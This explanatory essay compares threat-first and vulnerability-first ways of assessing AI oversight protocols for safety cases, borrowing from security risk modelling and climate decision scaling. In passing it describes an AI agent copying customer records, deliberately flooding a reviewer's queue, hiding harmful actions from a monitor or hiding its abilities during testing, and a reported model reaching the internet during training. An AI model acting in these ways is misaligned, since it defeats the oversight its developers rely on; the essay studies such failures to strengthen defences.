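# Vulnerability-First and Threat-First Assessment of AI Oversight Protocols

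## Safety cases, oversight protocols and the two places to start

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power plants, aircraft and self-driving vehicles, and developers of advanced AI have begun to do the same. A safety case for an AI system may have to rely on an oversight protocol, which is the set of monitoring, review and shutdown arrangements that should prevent serious harm even if the AI cannot be trusted. Whoever writes the safety case then has to show that the protocol will work.

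Assessors can do that work in two orders. In a threat-first assessment, they list threats, then check whether the protocol withstands each one. In a vulnerability-first assessment, they find the conditions under which the protocol fails, then work out what could cause those conditions. Specialists in computer security and climate adaptation faced versions of this choice well before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI model, and most of the evidence on it comes from outside AI.

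### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, write and run code on its servers. The objective, or top claim, might be that the agent will not cause serious harm to the company's customers. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that together would make it true, such as that a monitor notices harmful actions, that a person recognises them as harmful, and that the company can stop the agent in time. Evidence supports each smaller claim, such as test results for the monitor, staffing records and timings from shutdown drills. Scope, or context, specifies what the claim covers, in this case one version of one model with a given set of tools. If the company later gives the agent access to its payment system,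 the old safety case no longer applies.

The safety frameworks that AI companies publish set an organisation's policy for managing risk, while a safety case assesses a single system. A developer can use a safety case to explain how it followed its framework, including the parts that call for judgement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes that developers could rely on safety cases for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deploy a system, and that regulators could use them to check compliance.

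OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity. Under these guidelines, several senior managers review each safety case and any one of them can veto the training run, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, 2026). The managers in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI had already begun applying the guidelines when it published them, and expected to revise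 them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November 2026. It describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. A rule about who may veto a safety case does not specify how the person writing the case should look for the protocol's weak points.

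### An oversight protocol and its breaking points

The company in the example has a protocol with three parts. An automated monitor, perhaps itself an AI model, reads each action the agent takes and flags suspicious ones. A human reviewer looks at the flagged actions. If the reviewer judges one harmful, a shutdown procedure halts the agent and cuts off its access to the servers. Developers build such protocols partly because they cannot yet rely on alignment alone, meaning that they have made the model behave as they intend. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI takes this position about its own models and depends mainly on isolation and monitoring while a model is still in research.

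The protocol fails if it performs below the level the company requires, called the performance threshold. Suppose the threshold is that the agent stops within an hour of its first harmful action. A failure condition is then any state of the system or its surroundings in which the agent does not stop within that hour.

OpenAI has published timings for a real chain of this kind. In September 2026, one of its research models gained limited access to the internet during training. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The chain therefore met a three-hour threshold but not a one-hour one. Nearly all the delay came after a person had started checking, so a faster monitor would have helped little. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a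 model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people take to decide on the order. If a model reaches the internet, the job now stops automatically.

A threat is a circumstance or event that could cause harm, and a threat model describes who or what might cause it, with what abilities and by what route. A vulnerability is a weakness, in the system or around it, through which a threat can do damage. Vulnerabilities are easy to confuse with failure conditions. For example, having only one reviewer on the night shift is a vulnerability, and the failure condition occurs when the monitor flags more actions than that reviewer can read within the hour.

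A threat-first assessor of this protocol begins by listing threats. These might include an agent that tries to copy customer records out of the company, an outsider who tries to turn the agent against its owner, and an employee who misuses the agent. For each threat, the assessor asks whether the monitor would flag the actions, whether the reviewer would understand them, and whether the halt would come within the hour. In the finished safety case, the assessor claims that the protocol withstands every threat on the list, and must also argue that the list covers enough threats.

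A vulnerability-first assessor begins with the hour and asks what could make the stop late. The monitor might be out of service, the reviewer might face too long a queue, or the halt command might fail to reach one of the servers. The assessor then looks for causes. A long queue, for example, could come from a staff holiday, a software fault or an AI creating it on purpose. The finished safety case claims that safeguards keep the protocol out of these conditions, and it needs an argument that the assessor examined a wide enough range of them. One of OpenAI's September guidelines takes a similar approach. IT之家 reports that if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected training run should pause automatically. The rule depends only on the missed deadline, so it works the same way whether the staff were asleep, overloaded or deceived.

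### Where the contrast comes from

In computer security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), published for federal agencies, distinguishes three kinds of analysis by where they start. A threat-oriented analysis starts from the sources of harm and the events they might cause. An asset/impact-oriented analysis starts from what the organisation most needs to protect and the losses it most fears. A vulnerability-oriented analysis starts from weaknesses.

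All three use the same model of risk, in which a threat source initiates a threat event, the event exploits a vulnerability, and the result is an adverse impact. NIST defines a threat broadly, as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation, individuals or the nation through an information system, so human error, worn-out equipment and hurricanes all qualify. For hostile threat sources, the model also includes capability, intent and targeting. Vulnerabilities can lie in information systems, including their internal controls and security procedures, or in their surroundings, such as an organisation's governance and external relationships. An assessment of an oversight protocol therefore covers tired reviewers and a vague chain of command as well as bugs in the monitor.

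The starting point matters because assessors run out of time and ideas before they can list every threat and every weakness. With complete lists, either order would trace the same chains from source to harm. An assessor who starts from threats looks for the weaknesses those threats would use, and may never consider a weakness that no listed threat touches. Starting from weaknesses, an assessor can miss an attacker who comes through a part of the system that everyone thought sound. This is a reason to expect different omissions from the two orders and to try the second after finishing the first, but it does not show which order omits more.

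The other half of the vocabulary comes from climate adaptation planning. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a top-down approach that begins by predicting a region's future climate in as much detail as possible. Planners then devise options to suit the forecast and choose among them. The bottom-up approach, which Helgeson notes is also called "vulnerability-first", begins with a proposed plan, a measure of its performance, and a threshold on that measure. Planners then work backwards to find the climatic conditions that would push the plan below the threshold.

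Helgeson's example comes from Brown and colleagues, who call their version of the approach decision scaling, and concerns the reservoirs that supply metropolitan Boston. The plan is to leave the reservoirs as they are, and the threshold is a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. A model of the reservoirs then shows which combinations of rainfall and temperature take reliability below 95%. All such combinations within the range examined make up the failure region. Climate scientists come in only at this point, and they have to estimate how likely the Boston area is to become that dry, which is a much narrower task than producing a full forecast.

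Helgeson gives two main reasons for the shift away from top-down planning. Detailed projections are slow and expensive, and the choices behind them favour accuracy in some variables, which may not be the ones that matter to the decision. Projections can also be overconfident, so that planners who tailor their options to the most likely futures consider too narrow a set. Both objections also apply to threat lists. A detailed threat model takes effort to build, its details may have little bearing on whether the protocol holds, and a confident one can draw attention away from threats it leaves out.

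The bottom-up approach has drawbacks too. "Too dry" covers both mild and catastrophic shortfalls, so the planner can't tell bad outcomes apart. The failure region is also specific to one plan, so someone has to work it out again if the reservoirs are enlarged or a second night reviewer is hired.

The security and climate terms do not correspond exactly. A vulnerability-oriented analysis in the NIST sense can start from any weakness the analyst knows of. Helgeson's vulnerability-first planning starts from a stated threshold and searches for whatever would breach it, so it also resembles asset/impact-oriented analysis. The vulnerability-first assessment of an oversight protocol follows the climate planners in starting from a threshold, because an analyst needs one to tell which of the protocol's many imperfections count as failures.

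### Deep uncertainty

The climate planners worked backwards because they could not get probabilities they trusted. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Helgeson extends the idea to doubts about which actions are available and how to value the outcomes.

Standard decision theory sets a decision out as a table with a row for each action, a column for each way the world might turn out, and a consequence in every cell. Given a probability for each column and a value for each consequence, the rational choice is the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. Under deep uncertainty nobody can defend a single set of probabilities, and the columns themselves may be in doubt. Helgeson's main point is that someone has to draw up the table before any rule for choosing can apply, and that the applied methods are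 most useful at this earlier stage. Threat-first and vulnerability-first assessment can both be read as advice on how to draw the columns. A threat-first assessor draws one for each adversary or accident on the list, while a vulnerability-first assessor starts with two, one where the protocol holds and one where it fails. The second table still needs probabilities, but there are fewer of them to dispute.

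Security assessors already face this problem. NIST notes that the likelihood of attacks by advanced persistent threats, which are capable adversaries who keep trying over a long period, can be highly uncertain. It describes several ways to handle this, from assuming that such an attack is certain to happen in the foreseeable future to assuming that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. Two assessors could both follow this guidance, with one rating a threat as certain and the other rating the same threat as unlikely. Assessors could disagree at least as much about an AI that works against its overseers, because AI systems change every few months and past records may describe a model no longer in use.

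### Three disputed points

Deep uncertainty makes the vulnerability-first order attractive, but three disputes remain. One is about coverage, the share of all failures found in the analysis that a given description or list captures. A threat list captures the failures that analysts thought of, and NIST allows organisations to limit themselves to events that they or their peers have already observed. A search over conditions can find failures that nobody had attached to a threat, but only within the variables and ranges that the analyst chose. An analyst who never varies the length of the reviewer's queue, for example, will not find the failures that occur when it grows too long. Both orders depend on imagination, and the dispute is over where a lack of it does more harm.

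Adaptive adversaries raise a different difficulty. Rainfall over Boston does not depend on where the reservoirs are weak, but a capable adversary may study a protocol and target its failure region. A condition that would almost never arise by chance could then become the most likely one. NIST's sample threats include attackers who keep changing their methods in response to an organisation's defences. Defenders of the threat-first order can conclude that an assessment must begin with the adversary's aims and abilities. Their critics can argue the opposite, that if an adversary will look for the failure region, the assessor should find it first.

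Measurability may be the most practical of the three. The Boston analysis worked because reliability is a number that a model could relate to annual rainfall and temperature. Some properties of an oversight protocol are just as easy to record, such as the time from alert to halt, the number of flagged actions per reviewer, or the share of actions the monitor reads. But an assessor can't tell from a log how often the monitor misses harmful behaviour that an AI is deliberately hiding, because the log contains only what the monitor caught. A threat-first assessor also needs this miss rate to judge whether the protocol withstands a given threat, but can offer a reasoned opinion in its place. A vulnerability-first assessor needs something closer to a number to map a failure region.

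## The case for starting from threats

An assessor who starts from threats has a specific event to work on, such as the company's agent copying customer records to an outside server. The company can stage this as an exercise and count how often the monitor flags it. The assessor can estimate how often such an attempt will occur, rank it against other threats, and name the safeguard that should stop it. A failure condition such as "the reviewer's queue is too long" is harder to work with. The company can find out what happens when the queue is long, but nobody can say how often that will happen or how much to spend on preventing it until someone works out what would fill the queue.

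A list of possible failures can also grow without limit. The halt could come late because the monitor is down, a reviewer is ill, a password has expired, or two server clocks are out of step. Most of these faults will never hurt anyone. A threat-first assessor keeps a fault in the analysis only if a plausible actor or accident would cause serious harm through it. Threat lists can grow without limit too, but the assessor can shorten one by asking who has a motive, who has the means, and what has happened before.

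The usual definition of risk favours starting from threats. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that in safety engineering, a risk consists of something that can happen, the likelihood that it will, and the consequences if it does. A failure condition on its own has neither a likelihood nor a consequence. Touzet and colleagues want assessors to combine scenario building, which lays out the steps from a source of danger to a harm, with estimates of the outcome's likelihood and severity. They treat an AI model's capabilities as a source of risk rather than the risk itself, so a high score on a hacking test does not show how much damage will follow.

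Numbers also make an assessor's errors easier to find. A forecast of "significantly" more damage is consistent with almost any outcome. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and yearly losses do not change, its makers know they have something to fix.

### From a harm to a set of scenarios

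Murray and colleagues, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describe a six-step method. The modellers choose scenarios, break each one into parts that can be estimated, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose measures of AI capability, estimate how far AI raises each part of the risk, and combine the results. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to cyber attacks.

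In threat modelling, a scenario is one chain of events leading to harm. Before writing scenarios, the modellers choose which harm to count and in what unit, here economic damage in dollars. They then divide the risk by actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Actors range from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. Targets come from government lists of critical sectors such as healthcare and energy, and vectors include phishing and malware. These categories give 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail.

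The cyber study kept nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. The modellers favoured attacks that are common in the historical record. They dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic pairings of attacker and target, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and attacks in which AI would make little difference. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, so that the modellers could see whether AI lets the same attackers attack better-defended victims.

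For the company with the coding agent, the actor might be the agent itself, an outsider or an employee. The target might be customer records, the payment system or the company's own logs, and the vector might be a stolen password or the misuse of a legitimate tool. Even this small scheme gives 18 combinations. The assessor might write out the six that look most plausible and harmful.

### Event trees and fault trees

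Engineers have two standard ways of drawing a chain of events. Both were first used on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, such as an agent taking a harmful action. The monitor either flags the action or misses it. If the monitor flags it, the reviewer either recognises the harm or does not. If the reviewer recognises it, the halt either takes effect within the hour or comes too late. Suppose these three safeguards have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. All three work on one branch, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. The protocol fails on three others: the monitor misses the action (0.1), the reviewer misjudges it (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), or the halt is late (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036). The total probability of failure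 is 0.316, and reviewer error accounts for more than half of it.

A fault tree works backward from an unwanted result, which engineers call the top event. Here the top event is that the agent is still running an hour after its first harmful action. The analyst asks what could cause that result and joins the causes with gates. Any single cause under an OR gate is enough, while an AND gate requires all of its causes. The three failures in the event tree would sit under an OR gate. Below "the monitor misses the action" there might be an AND gate joining "the main monitor is down" and "the backup has not started". If the main monitor is down 2% of the time and the backup independently fails to start 10% of the time, the probability of both is 0.2%. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of faults that would cause the top event.

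Fault trees blur the contrast between the two orders of assessment because they begin with a failure. Murray and colleagues use something close to a fault tree to break down the probability that an attack succeeds, working back from the harmful event to the steps it requires. Their assessment is still threat-first, since they choose the actor, target and vector before drawing the tree. A tree for a ransomware gang will probably leave out a fault that only a careless employee would trigger.

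The modellers also have to decide how finely to divide the steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests, and they show where an attack is most likely to stall. But a list of specific ways into a network will leave some out, whereas an expert estimating whether a state's hackers would get in can draw on everything they know about such attacks. Murray and colleagues stop dividing a step when choosing sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

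### Putting numbers on the chain

The expected harm from one scenario over a year is:

*expected harm = frequency of initiating events × product of the conditional step probabilities × size of harm*

Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose outsiders try 20 times a year to obtain the customer records through the agent. The probability that the agent starts copying them is 0.5, the probability that the monitor then misses it is 0.2, and the probability that no later check stops the transfer is 0.1. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the company should expect 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 harmful events a year, or one every five years on average. If each costs $5 million, the expected harm is $1 million a year.

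The company can now work out what a safeguard is worth. Halving any one step probability or the number of attempts halves the expected harm, so the company should look for the cheapest halving. An improvement that cuts the monitor's miss rate from 0.2 to 0.1 would save $500,000 a year and be worth buying at $300,000.

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so Murray and colleagues work with ranges. They first estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI, from incident reports, statistics and expert review. Few modellers report testing whether their reviewers are paying attention, but Murray and colleagues ran one small test. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

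They estimate what AI adds using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. An expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if its AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Estimates at about five levels of difficulty link benchmark performance to the probability of that step. These links need renewing because a benchmark is no longer useful for comparing AI systems once they solve nearly all of its tasks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks and one of the two benchmarks in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% in May 2024 and Claude 4.5 solved 60% the following year.

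Expert elicitation is the structured gathering of expert judgements, done here with the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert makes estimates alone, the group discusses them, each expert revises, and the organisers combine the revised figures. For every quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills, so the team also tried using language models to simulate the experts.

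The modellers fit a probability distribution to each answer. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1 and can be skewed towards either end. For quantities such as attempts per year they use a PERT distribution, a relative of the Beta with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. With a minimum of 5 attempts, a most likely value of 20 and a maximum of 65, the mean is 25, because the distribution extends further above 20 than below it.

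A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves by drawing one value for each factor, multiplying the values through the chain, and repeating this many times. The modellers can use the spread of results to estimate, for example, the probability that annual damage will exceed a given sum. All the values in one draw come from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces pessimistic totals. The curves describe the experts' uncertainty about average values but not the variation around those averages. Murray and colleagues say this omission probably understates risks in which rare, enormous losses make up much of the total.

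In the cyber study, nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, and the team used simulated experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published them partly to help experts pinpoint where they disagree, and the method is useful for this even when the totals are unreliable.

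The evidence for oversight protocols is weaker. Murray and colleagues believe that the method extends to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks. A loss-of-control scenario also has no AI-free baseline to start from.

### An omitted scenario and a hidden correlation

Suppose the assessor of the coding agent left out the dishonest employee. This person makes only two attempts a year but knows the company well, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success. These attempts add 0.2 harmful events a year, which doubles the total to 0.4. If the company's limit was 0.3, the safety case reached the wrong conclusion even though every number in it was right.

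Risk modellers have a standard way to allow for routes missing from their model, called a leak term. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while making clear that they do not claim to have included every route. A realistic value would be hard to set, because the modeller would have to estimate how much the model had missed. They also favour attacks that have happened before, arguing that novel attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is weaker for an AI that works against its overseers, because there are so few past cases to select from.

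Correlation between steps can distort the result even when the list is complete. For example, half of the 20 attempts by outsiders could come from skilled attackers and half from unskilled ones, with the average probability at each step unchanged.

| Attacker | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.065 |
| Unskilled | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
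| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0325 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.01, as before. But the skilled attackers do well at every step, so the true chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.0325. The company should therefore expect 0.65 harmful events a year, more than three times the original figure. The formula is sound, but its inputs should be conditional probabilities. These are 0.5, 0.34 and 0.19, because the attackers who get past the early steps are mostly the skilled ones. An expert could easily picture an average attempt and estimate the averages instead.

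Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that helps with one step of an attack is likely to help with others. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, since a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues leave out the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who try it, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. They also warn that an AI system that hides its abilities during testing would make all the estimates based on those tests too low at once. The probability of this could matter more than any other number in the model.

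### Threat scenarios in company frameworks and the EU Code

Several AI companies already organise their safety frameworks around threats. Meta's framework traces causal pathways to each catastrophic outcome the company wants to prevent, and includes example scenarios such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network. xAI's framework identifies critical steps in major risk scenarios. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, Anthropic maps actors, attack pathways and harms to judge whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic also maps how an adversary could misuse a deployed model.

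*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, while the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models. None scored above 10% for updating its risk models with the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour.

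The companies did just as badly at finding new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. This is a serious weakness for a threat-first assessment, because a company that looks only within familiar categories is unlikely to discover that its list of risks is incomplete.

The evaluators who gave these marks all worked at SaferAI, which also developed the six-step method, so a low mark for risk modelling partly measures how far a company departs from their own approach. They scored written commitments, not what companies do in private, and Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 version of its framework. Stelling and colleagues also rank Meta just above Google DeepMind, whereas two assessments that count evidence from outside the frameworks as well put Google DeepMind ahead. The absence of published probabilities is much less a matter of judgement. Companies now name threats, but their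 frameworks do not include the estimates that give the threat-first order much of its appeal.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, follows the same order. Under the commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers of the most advanced models identify the systemic risks from a model, write scenarios for each one, and then model and estimate each risk. If they find the risks unacceptable, they then add safeguards and assess the risks again, according to the full process reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The modelling must use "at least state-of-the-art methods", but Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define these and that experts have not agreed on what they are.

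### A lower bound on risk

The report by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of its authors, including Malcolm Murray, had helped develop the scenario-based method. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may give only lower-bound estimates of risk, because any practical set of scenarios covers a fraction of what could happen. They also find no objective criteria for deciding when a set is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attack types, and loss of control is harder to cover because it lacks historical cases. Poor incident data and attackers who change tactics also make coverage harder.

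The estimate is a lower bound because leaving out a scenario cannot increase the total. Total expected harm is the sum of the scenarios' contributions, and none of them is negative. This assumes that the modellers have not overestimated the scenarios they included or counted the same events twice.

A lower bound on the rate of harmful events can show that a protocol is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. If the assessor finds 0.2 harmful events a year and the company's limit is 0.1, the protocol is unacceptable whatever scenarios are missing from the list. If the limit is 0.3, the protocol could still be unacceptable, because the missing scenarios might add more than 0.1. Murray and colleagues had suggested that a safety case could use scenario models as evidence that "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". Without a test of sufficiency, the assessor needs another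 way to justify the word "all".

Assessors can build the list of threats more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that works through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. An assessor who has gone through every category has a better argument for their list than one who picked well-known attacks. However, Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios potentially overwhelming, and their own method can take a month of experts' time for each scenario.

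Defenders of the threat-first order can accept all of this and still recommend it for ranking threats and safeguards. In the workshop report, Jackson and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit may require upper bounds, while lower-bound or directional estimates may be enough for prioritizing safeguards. Two models can produce very different estimates of expected damage but the same ranking of two safeguards. A company with a fixed budget has to choose between safeguards every year, whether or not its list of threats is complete.

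The ranking can still be wrong if the safeguards are more or less effective against the missing scenarios. Suppose outsiders cause 0.2 harmful events a year, and a better monitor would prevent half of them while a limit on data leaving the company would prevent a quarter. The monitor ranks first because it prevents 0.1 events a year and the data limit prevents 0.05. Now add the dishonest employee's 0.2 events, and suppose the monitor would prevent none of them and the data limit half. The data limit now prevents 0.15 events a year and the monitor only 0.1, so a company relying on the first ranking would have bought the wrong safeguard. An assessor can add a few invented scenarios and check whether the ranking changes, which takes far less work than completing the list.

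## The case for starting from failure conditions, as made in water planning

Water planners also work from incomplete lists of threats. To find out whether a reservoir system will cope with climate change, they have usually run a set of climate projections through their models and looked at how much water the system delivers under each one. A projection is one computer simulation of the future climate under assumed greenhouse gas emissions. A system that does well under every projection can still fail in a climate that none of them contains.

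Brown, Ghile and colleagues (2012), in *Decision scaling*, set out the vulnerability-first alternative, in which planners leave the projections until last.

### Why projections make a poor test

Climate projections come from general circulation models, which simulate the global climate on a coarse grid. Planners correct the output for known biases and "downscale" it to estimate local weather. They then feed these estimates into a model of river flow, and its output into a model of reservoirs and canals. Each stage involves choices that can change the result. Brown and colleagues cite a study of a water system in south-west England in which the results differed in important ways depending on which set of projections the analysts used.

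Even a large set of climate projections contains few samples compared with the thousands of years of weather that a statistical generator can produce. The models' biases may also keep a plausible and damaging climate out of the set. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the spread of the projections as a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty", a phrase they take from Stainforth and colleagues. The true range is at least that wide, and nobody knows how much wider. Jackson and colleagues similarly said that threat scenarios may give only a lower bound on risk.

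A wide range of projections is also hard to plan for. Maven's Notebook (2019), a California water news site, covered a state study that ran 20 projections through a model of the state's main water system. By mid-century, water exports from the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta to the south fell by 10% on average, but individual results ranged from a 44% fall to a 21% rise. A member of the California Water Commission asked whether such a range cast doubt on the predictions. The engineer presenting the study replied that warming and earlier snowmelt were fairly certain, but that annual river flow was not. With a range this wide, a manager could spend heavily on unneeded capacity by preparing for the 44% fall, or run out of water by preparing for the rise.

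### Three steps, with the projections last

Decision scaling begins with a performance threshold. Planners ask the people who depend on the system which past conditions caused trouble, and how bad conditions would have to get before they acted. The threshold can be economic, such as the point at which a project's benefits no longer exceed its costs. It can also come from users, as when groups around the Great Lakes specified the water levels they could accept. Planners then build a model that calculates the system's performance from the climate.

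The planners then run a stress test, varying the climate across every remotely plausible condition and recording where performance crosses the threshold. They ignore likelihood at this stage because leaving out climates that seem improbable would bring back the blind spots of the evidence behind that judgment. Someone still has to choose which variables to change and how far, so people can dispute how neutral the search is.

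Planners do not use projections until the third step, when they judge how much weight the failing conditions deserve. They can then ask whether a climate that requires action is more or less likely than one that does not, without having to predict what the future climate will be. This lets them use the projections at the broad scales where climate models are most reliable.

Ideally, the planners would weigh each projection by the models' track record. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

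*Pr(climate | projection) ∝ Pr(projection | climate) × Pr(climate)*

The first term on the right measures how often the models would produce this projection if that climate were actually coming. To estimate it, climate scientists would need a record of many past forecasts and their outcomes, which they don't have for the late 21st century. Brown and colleagues instead count the projections on each side of the threshold, giving each projection equal weight. They call the results subjective probabilities and recommend using them to set priorities.

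### The response function and the binary loss

Running a full chain of models for every possible climate would take too long, so planners can fit a shortcut called a climate response function:

*Y = g(v)*

Here *v* is a short list of climate statistics, such as average temperature and precipitation over 30 years or more, and *Y* is the system's performance over the same period. Once planners know *g*, they can estimate performance under a new projection almost instantly. If no function fits well, either climate has little effect on performance or its effect is hard to summarise, as with flash floods in small river basins, which depend more on local weather than on long-term averages. It is useful to learn this before paying for a major climate study.

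The threshold then divides the climates into those in which the plan fails and those in which it holds. The expected loss from a decision *d* is its probability-weighted average loss over all the states of the world:

*r(d) = Σ L(d, θᵢ) × Pr(θᵢ)*

Brown and colleagues replace the usual loss, which might be in dollars, with a binary one. The loss is 1 if *Y* is below the threshold and 0 if *Y* is at or above it. With only two states, the sum becomes:

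*r(d) = 1 × Pr(fails) + 0 × Pr(holds) = Pr(fails)*

The expected loss is therefore the probability of the conditions that cause failure. If 12 of 100 equally weighted climates cause failure, the total loss is 12 and the average is 0.12, which is also the share that cause failure.

Murray and colleagues' formula for expected harm multiplies frequency, probability and the size of the harm. The binary loss leaves out the size, so analysts can start without estimating what a dry year would cost. It also keeps disagreements about likelihood separate from disagreements about cost, which a single dollar figure would combine.

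### The Boston reservoirs

Brown and colleagues tried the method on a simplified version of the Quabbin and Wachusett reservoirs, which supply metropolitan Boston. They set the threshold at 95% reliability, a typical planning target that they chose arbitrarily for the example. This threshold allows at most two years of shortage in 50. They assumed that the city draws 300 million gallons a day, the most the system can safely supply. Actual demand was well below this, so the results are not a forecast for Boston.

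To find out which features of the climate affected the reservoirs' reliability, Brown and colleagues generated 50,000 years of synthetic net inflow (the water entering the reservoirs minus evaporation). They cut the series into 50-year segments and calculated reliability for each. Average annual net inflow explained 98% of the variance in reliability between segments. The timing of inflow within a year had no effect, because the reservoirs hold enough water to carry a surplus from one year to the next.

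This strong relationship meant that a simple response function was enough. Brown and colleagues used existing regression equations to estimate streamflow from temperature and precipitation, and then calculated reliability from streamflow. Reliability hardly changed across most of the climates they tried, but it dropped steeply where temperature rose a lot and precipitation rose only a little, because warmer land and plants return more water to the air before it reaches the reservoirs.

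They then placed 39 projections on this map, all assuming the same path for greenhouse gas emissions. In each of four periods between 2000 and 2100, the median projection left reliability well above 95%. A few projections fell below the threshold, one of them far below. The estimated probability of failure was less than 15% in every period, which corresponds to at most five projections. Brown and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not call for immediate action.

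Some moderately hot projections with little extra precipitation brought the system close to the threshold or below it. The hottest projections did not, because they also had enough extra precipitation to make up for the heat. Planners often pick the most extreme projections to bracket the uncertainty, assuming that everything else will fall in between. Here, a planner who tested only the hottest ones would have concluded that the reservoirs were safe. The most extreme climate projections do not necessarily produce the worst performance, and planners need a model of the system to see how the two are related.

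The map depends on what Brown and colleagues held constant. They kept the climate's year-to-year variability and the tendency of dry years to follow one another at historical levels, and they ignored the extra evaporation from warmer reservoirs. If dry years began to cluster more, reliability would fall even if average rainfall stayed the same. The 98% figure is little reassurance here, because all the segments came from one statistical model of inflow, and dry years clustered more in some segments than in others mainly by chance.

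Brown and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add a final task of managing the risk that remains after the decision. A city that decides not to enlarge its reservoirs can still plan for a multi-year drought, monitor the climate, and check whether the one very bad projection starts to look more likely.

### California's State Water Project

The Boston example used one measure of performance and two climate variables, and in 2012 the method had not yet been shown to handle a large system. California's Department of Water Resources has since applied it to the State Water Project, one of the largest water systems in the United States. The project stretches more than 700 miles and provides water to 27 million people, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet.

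The department worked with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where the method began. *Decision Scaling Evaluation of Climate Risks to the State Water Project* (Schwarz, Ray and Arnold, 2019) describes the design. The team combined daily weather records from 1950 to 2013 with a tree-ring reconstruction of Sacramento-area river flows back to the year 900, which gave them many more droughts than modern records contain. One model turned the weather into streamflow, and another simulated how operators would run the State Water Project together with the federal Central Valley Project. The team used projections only to judge how much concern each weakness deserved.

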